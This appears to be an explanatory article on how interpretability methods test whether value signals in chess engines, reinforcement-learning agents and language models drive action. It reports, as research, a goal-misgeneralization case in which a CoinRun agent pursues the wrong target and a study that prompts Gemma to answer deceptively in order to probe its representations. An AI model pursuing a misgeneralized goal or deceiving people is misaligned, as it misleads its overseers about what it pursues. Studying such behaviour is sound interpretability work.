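# Testing whether internal value representations drive action

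## What is a value representation, and how can one be changed?

A value representation is any activity inside an agent, whether an animal's brain or an artificial neural network, that tracks how good a situation or an option is. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program based on the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero, contains a simple example. It passes each position through a neural network with two main outputs, which LCZero's *Alphazero Primer* describes. The policy output assigns a probability to every legal move, and the value output gives the expected result of the game. Suppose the value output is 70% for a position. The program may pick its moves to raise that number, in which case the value output helps drive its play. Or the moves may come from elsewhere in the network, and the 70% only reflects how games from such positions tend to end. Watching the program play can't distinguish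 these two cases, because a strong player with an accurate estimate could produce the same games in both.

A value of "70%" from AlphaZero, or from Leela until July 2019, was an expected score and not a chance of winning, because both counted a draw as half a win, as LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. A position with 70% wins and 30% losses scores 70%, and so does one with 40% wins and 60% draws. Newer Leela networks output the probabilities of a win, draw and loss separately. In one example from the post, they are 395, 324 and 281 per thousand, which gives an expected score of about 56% although the chance of winning is below 40%. Anyone trying to raise "the value" in such a network has to say which of these numbers they mean.

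### Reward, return and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. In chess the reward usually comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from a given moment on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

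G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observed state into probabilities over actions.

The value of a state, V(s), is the return an agent can expect when it starts in state s and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the return it can expect when it first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. V is the average of Q over the available actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one. If an agent goes left three times in four, and left has a Q of 8 while right has a Q of 4, then V is 7. Both quantities depend on the policy, so a winning endgame has a low value for a player who cannot finish it. The true values are rarely known, so agents use learned estimates.

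One common way to learn them is to compare each estimate with the one that follows it. The temporal-difference error is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

δ = R + γV(next state) − V(current state)

A positive error means the step went better than the old estimate implied. For example, suppose an agent walks through rooms A, B and C and receives a reward of 10 on leaving C, which ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent's current estimates are 5 for A, 8 for B and 6 for C.

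| Step | Reward | 0.9 × next value | Current value | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 7.2 | 5 | +2.2 |
| B to C | 0 | 5.4 | 8 | −2.6 |
| C to exit | 10 | 0 | 6 | +4.0 |

After each step the agent shifts the old estimate by some fraction of the error. With a fraction of one half, A rises to 6.1, B falls to 6.7 and C rises to 8. B moves away from its true value of 9 because its correction relied on the estimate for C, which was too low. Repairing this takes further walks. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* derives that the errors, each discounted by how late it occurs, add up to the gap between the actual return and the first estimate. Here the sum is 2.2 − 2.34 + 3.24 = 3.1, which matches the gap between the actual return from A, 8.1, and the estimate of 5.

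This arithmetic does not choose actions. The chapter separates the prediction problem (estimating the value of a given policy) from the control problem (finding the best policy), and its example of a drive home from work involves only prediction. The driver initially expects the trip to take 30 minutes. Rain raises the estimate to 40, a quick run on the highway lowers it to 35, a slow truck brings it back to 40, and the trip ends up taking 43. The driver never changes route in response to these estimates. The example also counts elapsed minutes as positive reward, so a longer drive has a higher "value". A footnote adds that someone trying to minimize travel time would have to flip the sign. An agent can therefore have an accurate value estimate for a quantity that it does nothing to increase.

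The question of whether a value signal drives action concerns expected return, not "values" in the everyday sense of moral or personal commitments, but research on language models uses the phrase "value neurons" for both. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) uses it for units whose activity predicts whether the model, continuing from the text so far, will reach a correct answer. This is V(s) with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model does not output this number, so Xu and colleagues recover it by training a separate small network on the model's internal activity. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase for units tied to the human values in the Schwartz Values Survey, a psychological survey, such as conservation and self-transcendence.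 Su, Zhang and colleagues look for units that are active more often when a prompt describes one of these values than when it describes the opposite. A model's expected return on a problem could be very low while its answers still favor tradition over novelty.

### Reading and changing activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. For each input, the network computes a number for every unit in a layer, called the unit's activation. It computes these from the previous layer's activations, using weights that are set in training and stay the same for every input. Here h is the list of activations at one layer, which changes with the input. In a transformer, the design used in most language models and in recent Leela networks, h usually means the residual stream, the representation that passes from layer to layer. Researchers study h by probing, ablation, activation patching and steering.

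Probing reads the activations h without changing the network. A probe is a small model, often just a linear formula ŷ = w·h + b, that researchers fit to predict a quantity from h, using examples with known answers, such as chess positions with known results. If the probe does well on new examples, the quantity is decodable from h. But a sufficiently flexible probe can score well even if the network doesn't represent the quantity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends simple probes and a control task, in which the probe tries to learn random labels from the same activations. Only accuracy above the score on the control task is evidence that the network represents the quantity.

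Ablation removes something from h. The experimenter sets chosen activations to zero, or to their average over a dataset, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The input and the weights stay fixed. A finer version removes a single direction w, for example the one that a probe reads:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Projecting a direction w out of an activation h removes only the component of h along w, whereas zeroing whole units removes everything those units carry. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is also an arbitrary choice, since it has no special meaning for an activation.

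They prefer activation patching, which replaces activations with others that the same network produced on a different input. In their example, the experimenter wants to find where a language model looks up a landmark's location. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen part of h with the saved values. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, the overwritten part carries information about which landmark the sentence names. The weights and the second prompt stay fixed, and so does everything the two prompts share, such as being English sentences about a landmark's location. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would vary the language instead of the landmark. The patch does not hold the later computation fixed, because every layer after it works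 from the altered activations.

The direction of the patch also matters. Copying activations from a run that shows the behavior into a run that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore it, while copying in the other direction tests whether the replaced activations are necessary to maintain it. The results can differ when a network has backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe language models in which such a component takes over after an experimenter disables the main one, in one reported case compensating for about 70% of the loss. A weak effect from ablation or patching therefore does not prove that the original component played no role in the behavior.

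Steering adds a vector to h while the network runs:

h becomes h + αv

The vector v sets the direction of the push, and the number α sets its strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a common choice for v, the difference of means, which is the average activation over examples that show some property minus the average over matched examples that do not. Suppose a layer has two units whose average activations are (2, 5) in positions that a chess program went on to win and (1, 1) in positions that it lost. Then v is (1, 4), and with α at 0.5 a state h of (1.5, 2) becomes (2, 4). A negative α pushes the other way. The weights and the input do not change, and the remaining layers process the shifted state, so the same vector can have different effects in different contexts, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes. A large α can also move h to a state that the network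 would never produce by itself. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence that a direction influences behavior, but caution that it does not reveal how, because one vector may disturb several features at once.

### Why decoding is correlational evidence

A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use what the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this disconnect among the main limitations of the method. It can arise in several ways. The probe may detect something that is only correlated with its target. In chess, for example, the side with more pieces usually wins, so a probe for winning chances may just be detecting the piece count. The network may also have computed the quantity at an early layer for some purpose and left it in h, where no later layer uses it. Finally, a powerful enough probe can compute the quantity itself. Given only the board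 as input and enough training, it would learn to evaluate chess positions without the network.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured this gap in a small Google language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false statements deceptively and used a probe that reads truth from its activations. With a sparse autoencoder, they split the activations into 16,384 features, each a separate direction. They ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer is to each. The top 100 of the two rankings had 12 features in common. Ablating 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The difference was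 smaller in a stricter check, which ranked the features on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other. In that check, ablating the shared features flipped 12% of the answers and ablating the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The probe did point to features with some influence on the answer, but its weights were a poor guide to which ones mattered most.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of h that correspond to the objects flips the answer, although probes recover little from those parts. In the final layer, probes read the count easily from the same parts, but patching them no longer affects the answer. The paper therefore recommends using both probing and patching. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should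 use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they then have to confirm by other means, such as causal interventions.

### Forecasts and goals

A forecast is a representation that predicts what will happen without setting what the system works toward, whereas a goal is a representation that sets the outcome the system chooses its actions to bring about. *Intention* (Thompson 1998), an encyclopedia entry on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's book of the same name, describes her example of a similar contrast. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and lists what goes into the basket. If the list and basket don't match, the detective corrects the list, whereas the shopper changes what is in the basket. The two lists may contain the same words and differ only in how they are used. Temporal-difference learning corrects a value estimate the way the detective corrects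 the list, changing it with each update to fit the rewards that arrived. The trained system may still choose its actions by that estimate, but influencing action isn't enough to make a representation a goal. A forecast of rain leads a walker to take an umbrella but doesn't determine where the walker is going. An experimenter who raises a chess network's value estimate from 70% to 95% and sees different moves has learned that the estimate affects play, but needs further tests to learn whether it sets the outcome the program plays for.

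## When does a value estimate take part in choosing an action?

Whether a value estimate can affect an action depends first on the agent's design. Some agents take the action with the highest estimate, while others use the estimate only during training. A chess network such as Leela's can work either way, depending on how someone runs it. To compare these designs, suppose an agent can go left, with an estimated Q of 0.6, or right, with an estimated Q of 0.4. An experimenter adds 0.3 either to the estimate for right only, which gives 0.6 and 0.7, or to both estimates, which gives 0.9 and 0.7.

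### Q-learning

In Q-learning, a network learns to estimate Q(s,a) for every available action, and the trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose the agent reaches a fork where its estimates are 0.6 for left and 0.4 for right, so it goes left. If we add 0.3 to the estimate for right, the agent goes right instead, because 0.7 is higher than 0.6. It still goes left if we add 0.3 to both estimates, because the estimate for left remains 0.2 higher.

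Some agents choose less rigidly, with a softmax policy that makes an action more probable the higher its Q is:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

The temperature τ sets how strongly the policy favors the better action. With two actions, only the difference between their Q values matters. At τ = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 for left gives odds of e² to 1, so the agent goes left 88% of the time. If the experimenter adds 0.3 to right, left trails by 0.1 and its probability falls to 27%. Adding 0.3 to both instead leaves the probability of left at 88%. At τ = 1, the edit to right would lower the probability of left only from 55% to 48%, so a weak effect can also come from a high temperature.

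Adding 0.3 to both options' Q values raises V under the softmax policy from 0.58 to 0.88, a change that a probe would easily detect. The agent's behavior stays exactly the same, even though its Q values alone determine its actions. A null result after a uniform shift therefore does not show that value plays no role in choosing actions. An experimenter can produce such a shift accidentally, because V(s) is one number for the whole state, and raising it doesn't favor any action over another. An informative test needs an option-specific intervention, which changes the represented value of only one option.

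A uniform shift cancels out only if it covers every option the agent compares. Suppose the agent at the fork could also stop and collect a guaranteed reward of 0.8. At first it would stop. If the experimenter then added 0.3 to the values of left and right but not stopping, it would go left, because 0.9 is higher than 0.8.

### Actor-critic methods

An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) alongside a critic that estimates V. The critic's estimates matter through the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state:

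A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers it for actions with a negative advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method of this type, also limits how far one update can move the policy. The algorithm estimates the advantage from the rewards that followed the action and the critic's value estimates for the states along the way.

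Suppose the policy at the fork still goes left and right equally often, so that V is 0.5. Left has an advantage of +0.1 and right of −0.1, and training makes left more probable. If the critic overestimates the state on the right by 0.3 but still estimates the fork at 0.5, the advantage of right becomes +0.2, and training makes right more probable instead. If the critic overestimates every state by 0.3, including the fork, the error largely cancels in the subtraction. During training, then, errors in the critic act much like errors in Q-learning's estimates, changing what the agent learns to do mainly when they differ between options.

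After training, the deployed agent samples its actions from the policy without using the critic. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that someone could replace a trained actor-critic agent's value network with a random function at test time without affecting its actions. Adding 0.3 to the value of right in a separate critic would have no effect either. Such a null result shows that the critic plays no part in choosing actions at deployment, but the policy network may still contain its own value representation, which an edit to the critic would not change.

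### Shared networks

The actor and critic often share layers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which one trunk of layers processes the observation and two output heads produce action probabilities and a value estimate. Sharing saves computation, but predicting returns and choosing actions are different tasks that may need different features. A policy therefore does not necessarily need everything its critic represents. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO agents with separate networks outperformed agents with a shared network that had four times as many parameters. Separating the networks also increased the information in the actor's representation about which action led from one state to the next. The critic's representation carried less of this information and more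 about how successive states relate to each other.

A shared trunk also makes experiments harder to interpret. Editing only the value head still leaves the actions unchanged, but editing the trunk can change both the value estimate and the actions, because both heads use its output. If both change, the value estimate may not have caused the change in behavior.

In an early study, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained an agent with PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward, so the value output estimates the discounted probability of finishing the level. They used attribution, which divides an output among the activations that produced it, to trace which features of a hidden layer contributed to the value output. Some features responded to coins, which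 raised the value, and others to buzzsaws or enemies, which usually lowered it.

To check this reading, they made the network blind to individual hazards. They changed the weights of the following layer so that it ignored the direction for buzzsaws, which has the same effect as ablating that direction on every input. They did the same for enemies moving left, then ran each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each network failed, by the object that caused the failure.

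| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits were strikingly specific, although not complete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32% of levels because of them, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them. (Enemies can turn around, which may explain the extra failures with enemies moving right.)

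The experiment showed that features feeding the value output also affect behavior, but not that the value output itself does. The network's last layer computes one value and nine action scores from the same 512 units, and the value does not feed into the scores. Blinding the trunk to buzzsaws removed information from both. Hilton and colleagues also found moments when the value output was wrong. It once rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a background shape for a coin, and once fell from 94% to 85% because it mistook the agent for a buzzsaw. Neither error affected the agent's behavior, which Hilton and colleagues attributed to the errors being brief. But because the value output does not feed into the action scores, only the misread features could have affected behavior, however long the errors lasted.

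### Tree search in AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero and Leela normally use both outputs when they choose a move. Before each move the program runs many simulated lines of play. Every line starts from the current position and, at each position s that it passes, follows the move a with the highest score:

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through move a. P(s,a) is the prior probability that the policy head assigns to the move. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all moves in the position. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. A move to which the policy head assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as its visits accumulate.

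When a line of moves reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position once. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela's search subtracts the predicted probability of a loss from that of a win and passes the result back along the line, reversing the sign at each turn because one player's gain is the other's loss. The search scores checkmates and draws exactly by rule, without the network. When the search ends, Leela plays the move with the most visits.

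In the example, let c be 1, let both priors be 0.5 and hold the Q values fixed. After ten visits to left and six to right, left scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/11 = 0.78 and right scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 4/7 = 0.69, so the next visit goes left. Adding 0.3 to right's Q value raises its score to 0.99, so the next visit goes right instead. Over 100 visits, left gets about 80 without the edit and about 30 with it. Adding 0.3 to both Q values does not change the visits.

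Adding 0.3 to the output of the value head differs from adding 0.3 to every Q value, because the head evaluates each position for the player whose turn it is. The search therefore subtracts the 0.3 wherever the opponent is to move and adds it wherever the searching player is. A move with a single visit has only been evaluated with the opponent to move, so its Q value drops by 0.3. The Q value of a move with a deep tree below it averages over both kinds of position and may hardly change. A constant offset in the value head can change which moves the search prefers, even though an equal shift in all the Q values would not.

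The value head also matters more with more search. With a single evaluation, Leela plays the policy head's top move. As visits accumulate, the exploration bonus shrinks and Q mostly determines the choice of move. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a random value head would make AlphaZero play almost at random, while a policy head that gave every move the same prior would only weaken its play somewhat.

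A measurement by Sandmann and colleagues supports this. They collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which Leela's policy head prefers a wrong move, although a readout of an earlier layer finds the right one. On average, the policy head gives the right move a probability of only 16.9%. When they ran the search that Leela uses in training, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The priors favored other moves, so the evaluations of later positions must have redirected the search. Not all of this effect came from the value head, because nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, which the search scores exactly instead of using the value head's estimate.

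### The same network without search

Leela's network can also choose moves without a tree, most simply by playing the policy head's top move. Sandmann and colleagues ran the policy head this way on the website Lichess, where it earned ratings between about 2100 and 2300 against other programs. In this mode, the value head's output doesn't affect the move, just as the critic's output doesn't affect the actions of a deployed PPO agent. Editing the trunk could still change the move, since the two heads share it.

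A program can also play from the value head alone. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) describes how the program tries every legal move, evaluates each resulting position once and picks the one that is worst for the opponent. This is a greedy choice over Q values, so adding 0.3 to one move's value can change which move is chosen. On hard puzzles, this method typically performs about 150 rating points better than the policy head, but it takes longer because it needs an evaluation for every move. The claim that "Leela's value estimate drives its play" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the mode of play, since it can be true of the value-only program and false of the policy-only one with identical weights.

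Value estimates influence the moves even in policy-only mode, because the policy head was trained to match the visit counts of past searches, which depended on the value head. Evidence of look-ahead inside Leela's network suggests that the policy may also do some evaluation internally.

### Agreement between policy and value

A policy that had fully learned from the value estimates used to train it would usually pick the action that its own value head rates highest. An experimenter could check this without editing the network, by evaluating the state after each possible action and counting how often the policy chooses the action that leads to the highest-valued state. None of the following studies reports that count for ordinary play, but all of them find mismatches.

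In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained PPO agents on a version of CoinRun in which the coin always lay next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. The critic learned to give its highest values to states near that wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They then made the wall permeable. An agent that followed its critic would have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, while the critic's estimate fell. This rules out that the policy was choosing its actions by the critic's estimates. However, the setting was unfamiliar to both the policy and the critic, so the result doesn't show how often they disagree in normal levels.

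AlphaZero's training does not require its policy and value outputs to agree either. Its loss function compares the value output with the result of the game and the policy output with the search's visit counts, but has no term that compares the two outputs with each other. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero on small games with known solutions. It learned to play tic-tac-toe optimally, yet in some winning positions the policy output picked the winning move while the value output predicted a loss. The errors were largest in positions that had rarely or never come up in training.

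Grupen and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing the move probabilities from the search with a softmax over the values of the positions one move ahead. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In positions they had selected for large value errors, the divergence averaged 1.41 in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 0.975 in Connect Four. A modified training method, which sometimes chose moves by one-step value lookahead and added rotated, mirrored and inverted positions, reduced these averages to 0.327 and 0.425.

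The divergence is hard to translate into how often the search and the value head disagree. Grupen and colleagues' softmax has a temperature of 1, while the values range only from −1 to 1, so the value-based probabilities can never be very sharp. If one move wins (value 1) and seven draw (value 0), the softmax gives the winning move a probability of only 28%. A search that always plays the winning move would then show a divergence of 1.27, even though the value head also ranks that move first.

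Sandmann and colleagues come closest to directly counting how often the policy and value head favor different moves. In 97.0% of their 8,648 puzzles, Leela's value head gave a higher probability of winning after the right move than after the policy's preferred move. So in at least that share of the puzzles, the policy's move was not the one the value head rated highest. This sample is extreme because they chose the puzzles for the policy's mistakes. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the policy head solved 88.6%.

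Before any move is made, the value head's estimates are consistent with the policy head's behavior. The average winning probability is 21.6% in puzzles the policy fails, compared with 63.0% in puzzles it solves. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to V averaging over the moves the policy actually plays. Averaging the values of the positions one move ahead in this way gives a winning probability of 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate, while the average after the right move alone is about 76%. The value head thus predicts fairly accurately how this policy will do, including its tendency to miss the win, so an accurate V does not show that the policy picks the action with the highest Q.

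### The soft-optimal identity

There is a theoretical reason to expect value information in a policy anyway. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent maximizes its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and the optimal policy is the softmax over Q from the Q-learning example. Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / τ

Here V(s) is a "soft" value, equal to τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ), which includes the bonus for randomness. At the fork with τ = 0.1, it is 0.613. For left, (0.6 − 0.613)/0.1 is about −0.13, which is the logarithm of 0.88. Subtracting the equation for right from the one for left removes V, so anyone who knows τ can recover the gap of 0.2 between the Q values from the action probabilities alone. Xu and colleagues use this identity to motivate their search for value neurons in language models, and they say that it is not a proof.

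The identity doesn't establish that a network represents value or that its policy uses that representation. Both have to be tested by experiment. The identity gives the differences between Q values but not their level. If both options gain 0.3, V also gains 0.3 and the probabilities stay the same, so we can't tell from the policy's output whether the agent is in a good situation or a bad one. The identity also holds only for a policy that is optimal in this sense. Anyone can multiply the log probabilities of an untrained network by τ and call the results Q values, but nothing guarantees that they predict returns. Even when the identity holds exactly, it relates quantities without describing a mechanism. A lookup table with the entry "left, 88%" satisfies it at the fork without computing a value.

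### What the wiring leaves open

In Q-learning, at least, the estimate clearly causes the action, but training still fits it as a prediction. Temporal-difference updates move Q(s,a) toward R + γ max_b Q(next state, b), whether that raises or lowers it. Editing the estimate changes the agent's actions only in the way a false prediction would. Suppose the experimenter raises the estimate for going right to 0.7, while going right still returns 0.4 and going left returns 0.6. If the agent keeps learning and each update corrects half of the error, the estimate falls to 0.55 after the agent goes right once, and on its next visit the agent goes left again. If learning is switched off, the agent keeps going right and receives 0.4 each time instead of 0.6.

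## What would show that a representation is a goal and not a forecast?

When an experimenter changes a value signal and the agent acts differently, the signal may be any of several things that correlate with value: a forecast of success, a belief about where a wanted thing is, a trace of an action the agent has already chosen, or an evaluation the agent uses to select its action. The philosopher Julia Haas distinguishes computing over representations of facts from computing over representations of those facts as better or worse. The first three possibilities concern matters of fact, and only the evaluation ranks outcomes. But any of the four can affect behavior, so the experimenter has to look at how the behavior changes.

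### An apple and a pear

Suppose an agent moves one square at a time through a gridworld, a maze made of squares. An apple lies six steps away on the left, and a pear six steps away on the right, behind an open door. The apple is worth 0.8 to the agent and the pear 0.5. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the total, and the episode ends when the agent eats a fruit. Going to the apple yields 0.8 − 0.06 = 0.74 and going to the pear yields 0.44, so the agent goes to the apple. The agent can also stop at any time for a guaranteed 0.2.

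The agent keeps four things in memory: where each fruit is, how much each fruit is worth, the chance of reaching a fruit before time runs out, and its next move. It plans its route from the fruits' positions and worth, and it overwrites the next move at every step. At the start, the chance of reaching a fruit in time is close to 100%.

**Position.** The experimenter changes the apple's stored position to an empty square on the right. The agent walks there, around any walls in the way, and finds nothing. The edit redirects the whole trip without changing the agent's values, which are still 0.8 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear. If the experimenter instead stores the pear's square as the apple's position, the agent walks to the pear, as it might if its preference had changed. Moving the pear distinguishes the two cases, because an agent with an edited position still walks to the stored square.

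Suppose the edited number works as the pear's worth, and the experimenter raises it to 0.9. A trip to the pear now yields 0.84, so the agent should go to the pear, and follow it if it moves. If someone shuts the door, the shortest way to the pear takes ten steps and yields 0.80. The apple yields 0.74, so the agent should still take the detour. A smaller edit gives a more precise prediction. At a worth of 0.82, the pear yields 0.76 with the door open and 0.72 with it shut, so the agent should choose the pear in the first case and the apple in the second. These predictions assume that the agent trades the edited worth against steps at the same rate as before.

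**Expected success.** Late in an episode, the chance of reaching a fruit has fallen to 20%. The apple's expected worth is now 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the agent stops and takes the sure 0.2. If the experimenter edits the agent's estimate of the chance to 60%, the expected worth becomes 0.48 and the agent keeps walking to the apple. Its choice of fruit doesn't change, because the chance multiplies the worth of both fruits equally. The edit changes the agent's persistence, and would also change any confidence it reported.

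The agent is about to step left when the experimenter overwrites its chosen move with "right". The agent steps right, plans again from its new square, turns back and reaches the apple after eight steps instead of six.

Many real networks have no memory and recompute all of these signals from each observation, so an edit lasts one step unless the experimenter repeats it. If the experimenter keeps overwriting the move with "right", the agent walks right until it hits a wall. If the pear is on that path, the agent will reach it, and a test in only one maze would suggest that the agent had come to prefer pears.

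### Seven tests

An experimenter usually starts with a signal that correlates with value and does not know which of these roles it plays. The table gives the expected result of seven tests for each possible role. Each cell describes where the agent goes, unless it describes the signal itself.

| Test | Forecast of success | Belief about position | Trace of the chosen move | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
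| Decoding: fit a probe for value | Probe works | Probe works | Probe works | Probe works |
| Ablation: replace the signal with its average | Apple, but stops too early or too late | Where apples usually lie | Nowhere in particular | The nearer fruit |
| Uniform steering: change the signal equally for all options | Apple, with more persistence | A square beside the apple | Apple, no change | Apple, with more persistence |
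| Option-specific intervention: change it for one option | Apple | Empty square | One step right, then apple | Pear |
| Matched patching: copy the signal from a maze that differs only in the apple's position | Apple | The apple's square in the other maze | One step as in the other maze, then apple | Apple |
| New route: repeat the option-specific edit with the door shut | Apple | Empty square, by a detour | One move into the shut door, then apple | Pear, by a detour |
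| Change of worth: make apples worth 0.2 to the agent and read the signal | Signal stays the same | Signal stays the same | Signal switches from left to right | Signal for the apple falls |

Decoding can't distinguish between the four possibilities. The apple's position predicts return because nearby apples take fewer steps to reach, and "left" predicts return if most apples were on the left in training. Ablation shows whether the agent uses the signal, but the damage is often hard to interpret, because an agent that misses the apple may have lost track of either where the apple is or what it is worth.

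Uniform steering cannot distinguish a forecast from an evaluation. If the experimenter adds 0.3 to the worth of both fruits, the agent still prefers the apple. When the chance of success is 20%, the apple's expected worth rises from 0.16 to 0.22, so the agent keeps walking where it would have stopped. Raising the forecast of success has the same effect. If raising a signal for "things are going well" makes the agent more persistent, the signal could therefore be either a forecast or an evaluation. Raising the signal for the pear alone distinguishes the two, because the agent will switch to the pear only if the signal is an evaluation.

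The experimenter can distinguish a belief about the pear's position from an evaluation by using matched patching or by moving the pear after the edit. A new route around a shut door doesn't distinguish the two, since an agent with a false belief about the pear's position would also take one. The new route does distinguish both from a trace of the chosen move, because that trace doesn't include a destination.

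Lowering an outcome's worth, which animal researchers call outcome devaluation, distinguishes an evaluation from a forecast or a belief. When apples lose their worth, the preference for them changes, but the chance of reaching a fruit and the apple's position stay the same. The chosen move also changes, so this test cannot distinguish an evaluation from an action trace.

A genuine evaluation can also fail the new-route test if it evaluates actions instead of outcomes. Suppose a Q-learning agent learns to walk through the same maze, and an experimenter raises its estimate for stepping right from the starting square to 0.9. The agent steps right, but its estimates on the next square still favor the apple, so it steps back. If the edit stays in place, the agent keeps moving back and forth between the two squares. The edited number behaves much like an action trace, even though the agent uses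 such numbers to choose its actions. To send this agent to the pear, the experimenter would have to change the estimates along the whole path, and change them again whenever the pear moved.

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz draws a similar distinction between the expected value of actions and the intrinsic reward of outcomes. She argues that neither alone amounts to an agent's values.

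### Published criteria

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, call a representation evaluative if it represents how favorable something is to the model in its current context. Representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive. They test for three properties:

1. The model's preferences can be read from the representation, even for new kinds of task and in new contexts.
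2. When the model comes to value a task more or less, the representation's response to that task shifts too.
3. Steering with the representation alters the model's choices.

They conclude that a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma-3-27B, which they call the preference vector, has all three.

The second condition excludes descriptive signals that happen to correlate with preferences. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the same project, gives the example of a system that represents "this action leads to food". Such a signal would predict a hungry agent's choices very well, but it would stay the same after a meal, when the agent no longer wanted the food.

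An action trace could meet all three conditions. In the gridworld, "left" predicts that the agent prefers the apple, switches to "right" when apples lose their value, and changes the agent's behavior when an experimenter overwrites it. The agent's later return to its old course shows that the representation is only an action trace. The main experiment by Gilg and colleagues has no later step where such a return could appear. The model sees two tasks, picks one and completes it, so a single altered choice determines everything that follows.

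Their design rules out the simplest kind of trace. They fitted the probe to activations from prompts that contained only one task, so it could not have read a choice between two tasks. When they steered, they added the vector at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other, testing each pair in both orders. The effect followed the task, whereas a trace for "answer A" would have followed the position.

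A trace attached to the task itself is harder to rule out. Even with a single task, the model has to decide whether to do it or refuse, and the probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the answer. The direction could therefore mark tasks the model is about to carry out. Gilg and colleagues argue against a related explanation, that the vector only makes the model follow instructions to play a character more closely. Steering could make the model pick a harmless task while playing an evil character, which goes against those instructions. They acknowledge that their evidence doesn't rule out every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a task stands out in the prompt. In one version of the new-route test, researchers could block the model's first attempt at the chosen task and see whether it looks for another way to complete it.

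Forecasts and choices are also hard to separate in language models. Gilg and colleagues describe a typical chatbot as responding by predicting what a helpful assistant would say. If a model predicts that the assistant would pick a task about cheese, that prediction may cause it to pick the task. A representation of that prediction could meet all three conditions and still be a forecast of the assistant's behavior. A forecast of success at the task is easier to rule out, because telling a model that it hates cheese gives it little reason to predict that it will do worse on a math problem about cheese.

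All three conditions concern preferences and choices, but a goal should also affect how hard a system works. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* looked at the quality of models' work on four tasks, including writing essays and grant abstracts. Telling the models to make an effort improved their output on all four. The models' stated preferences did not seem to motivate better work.

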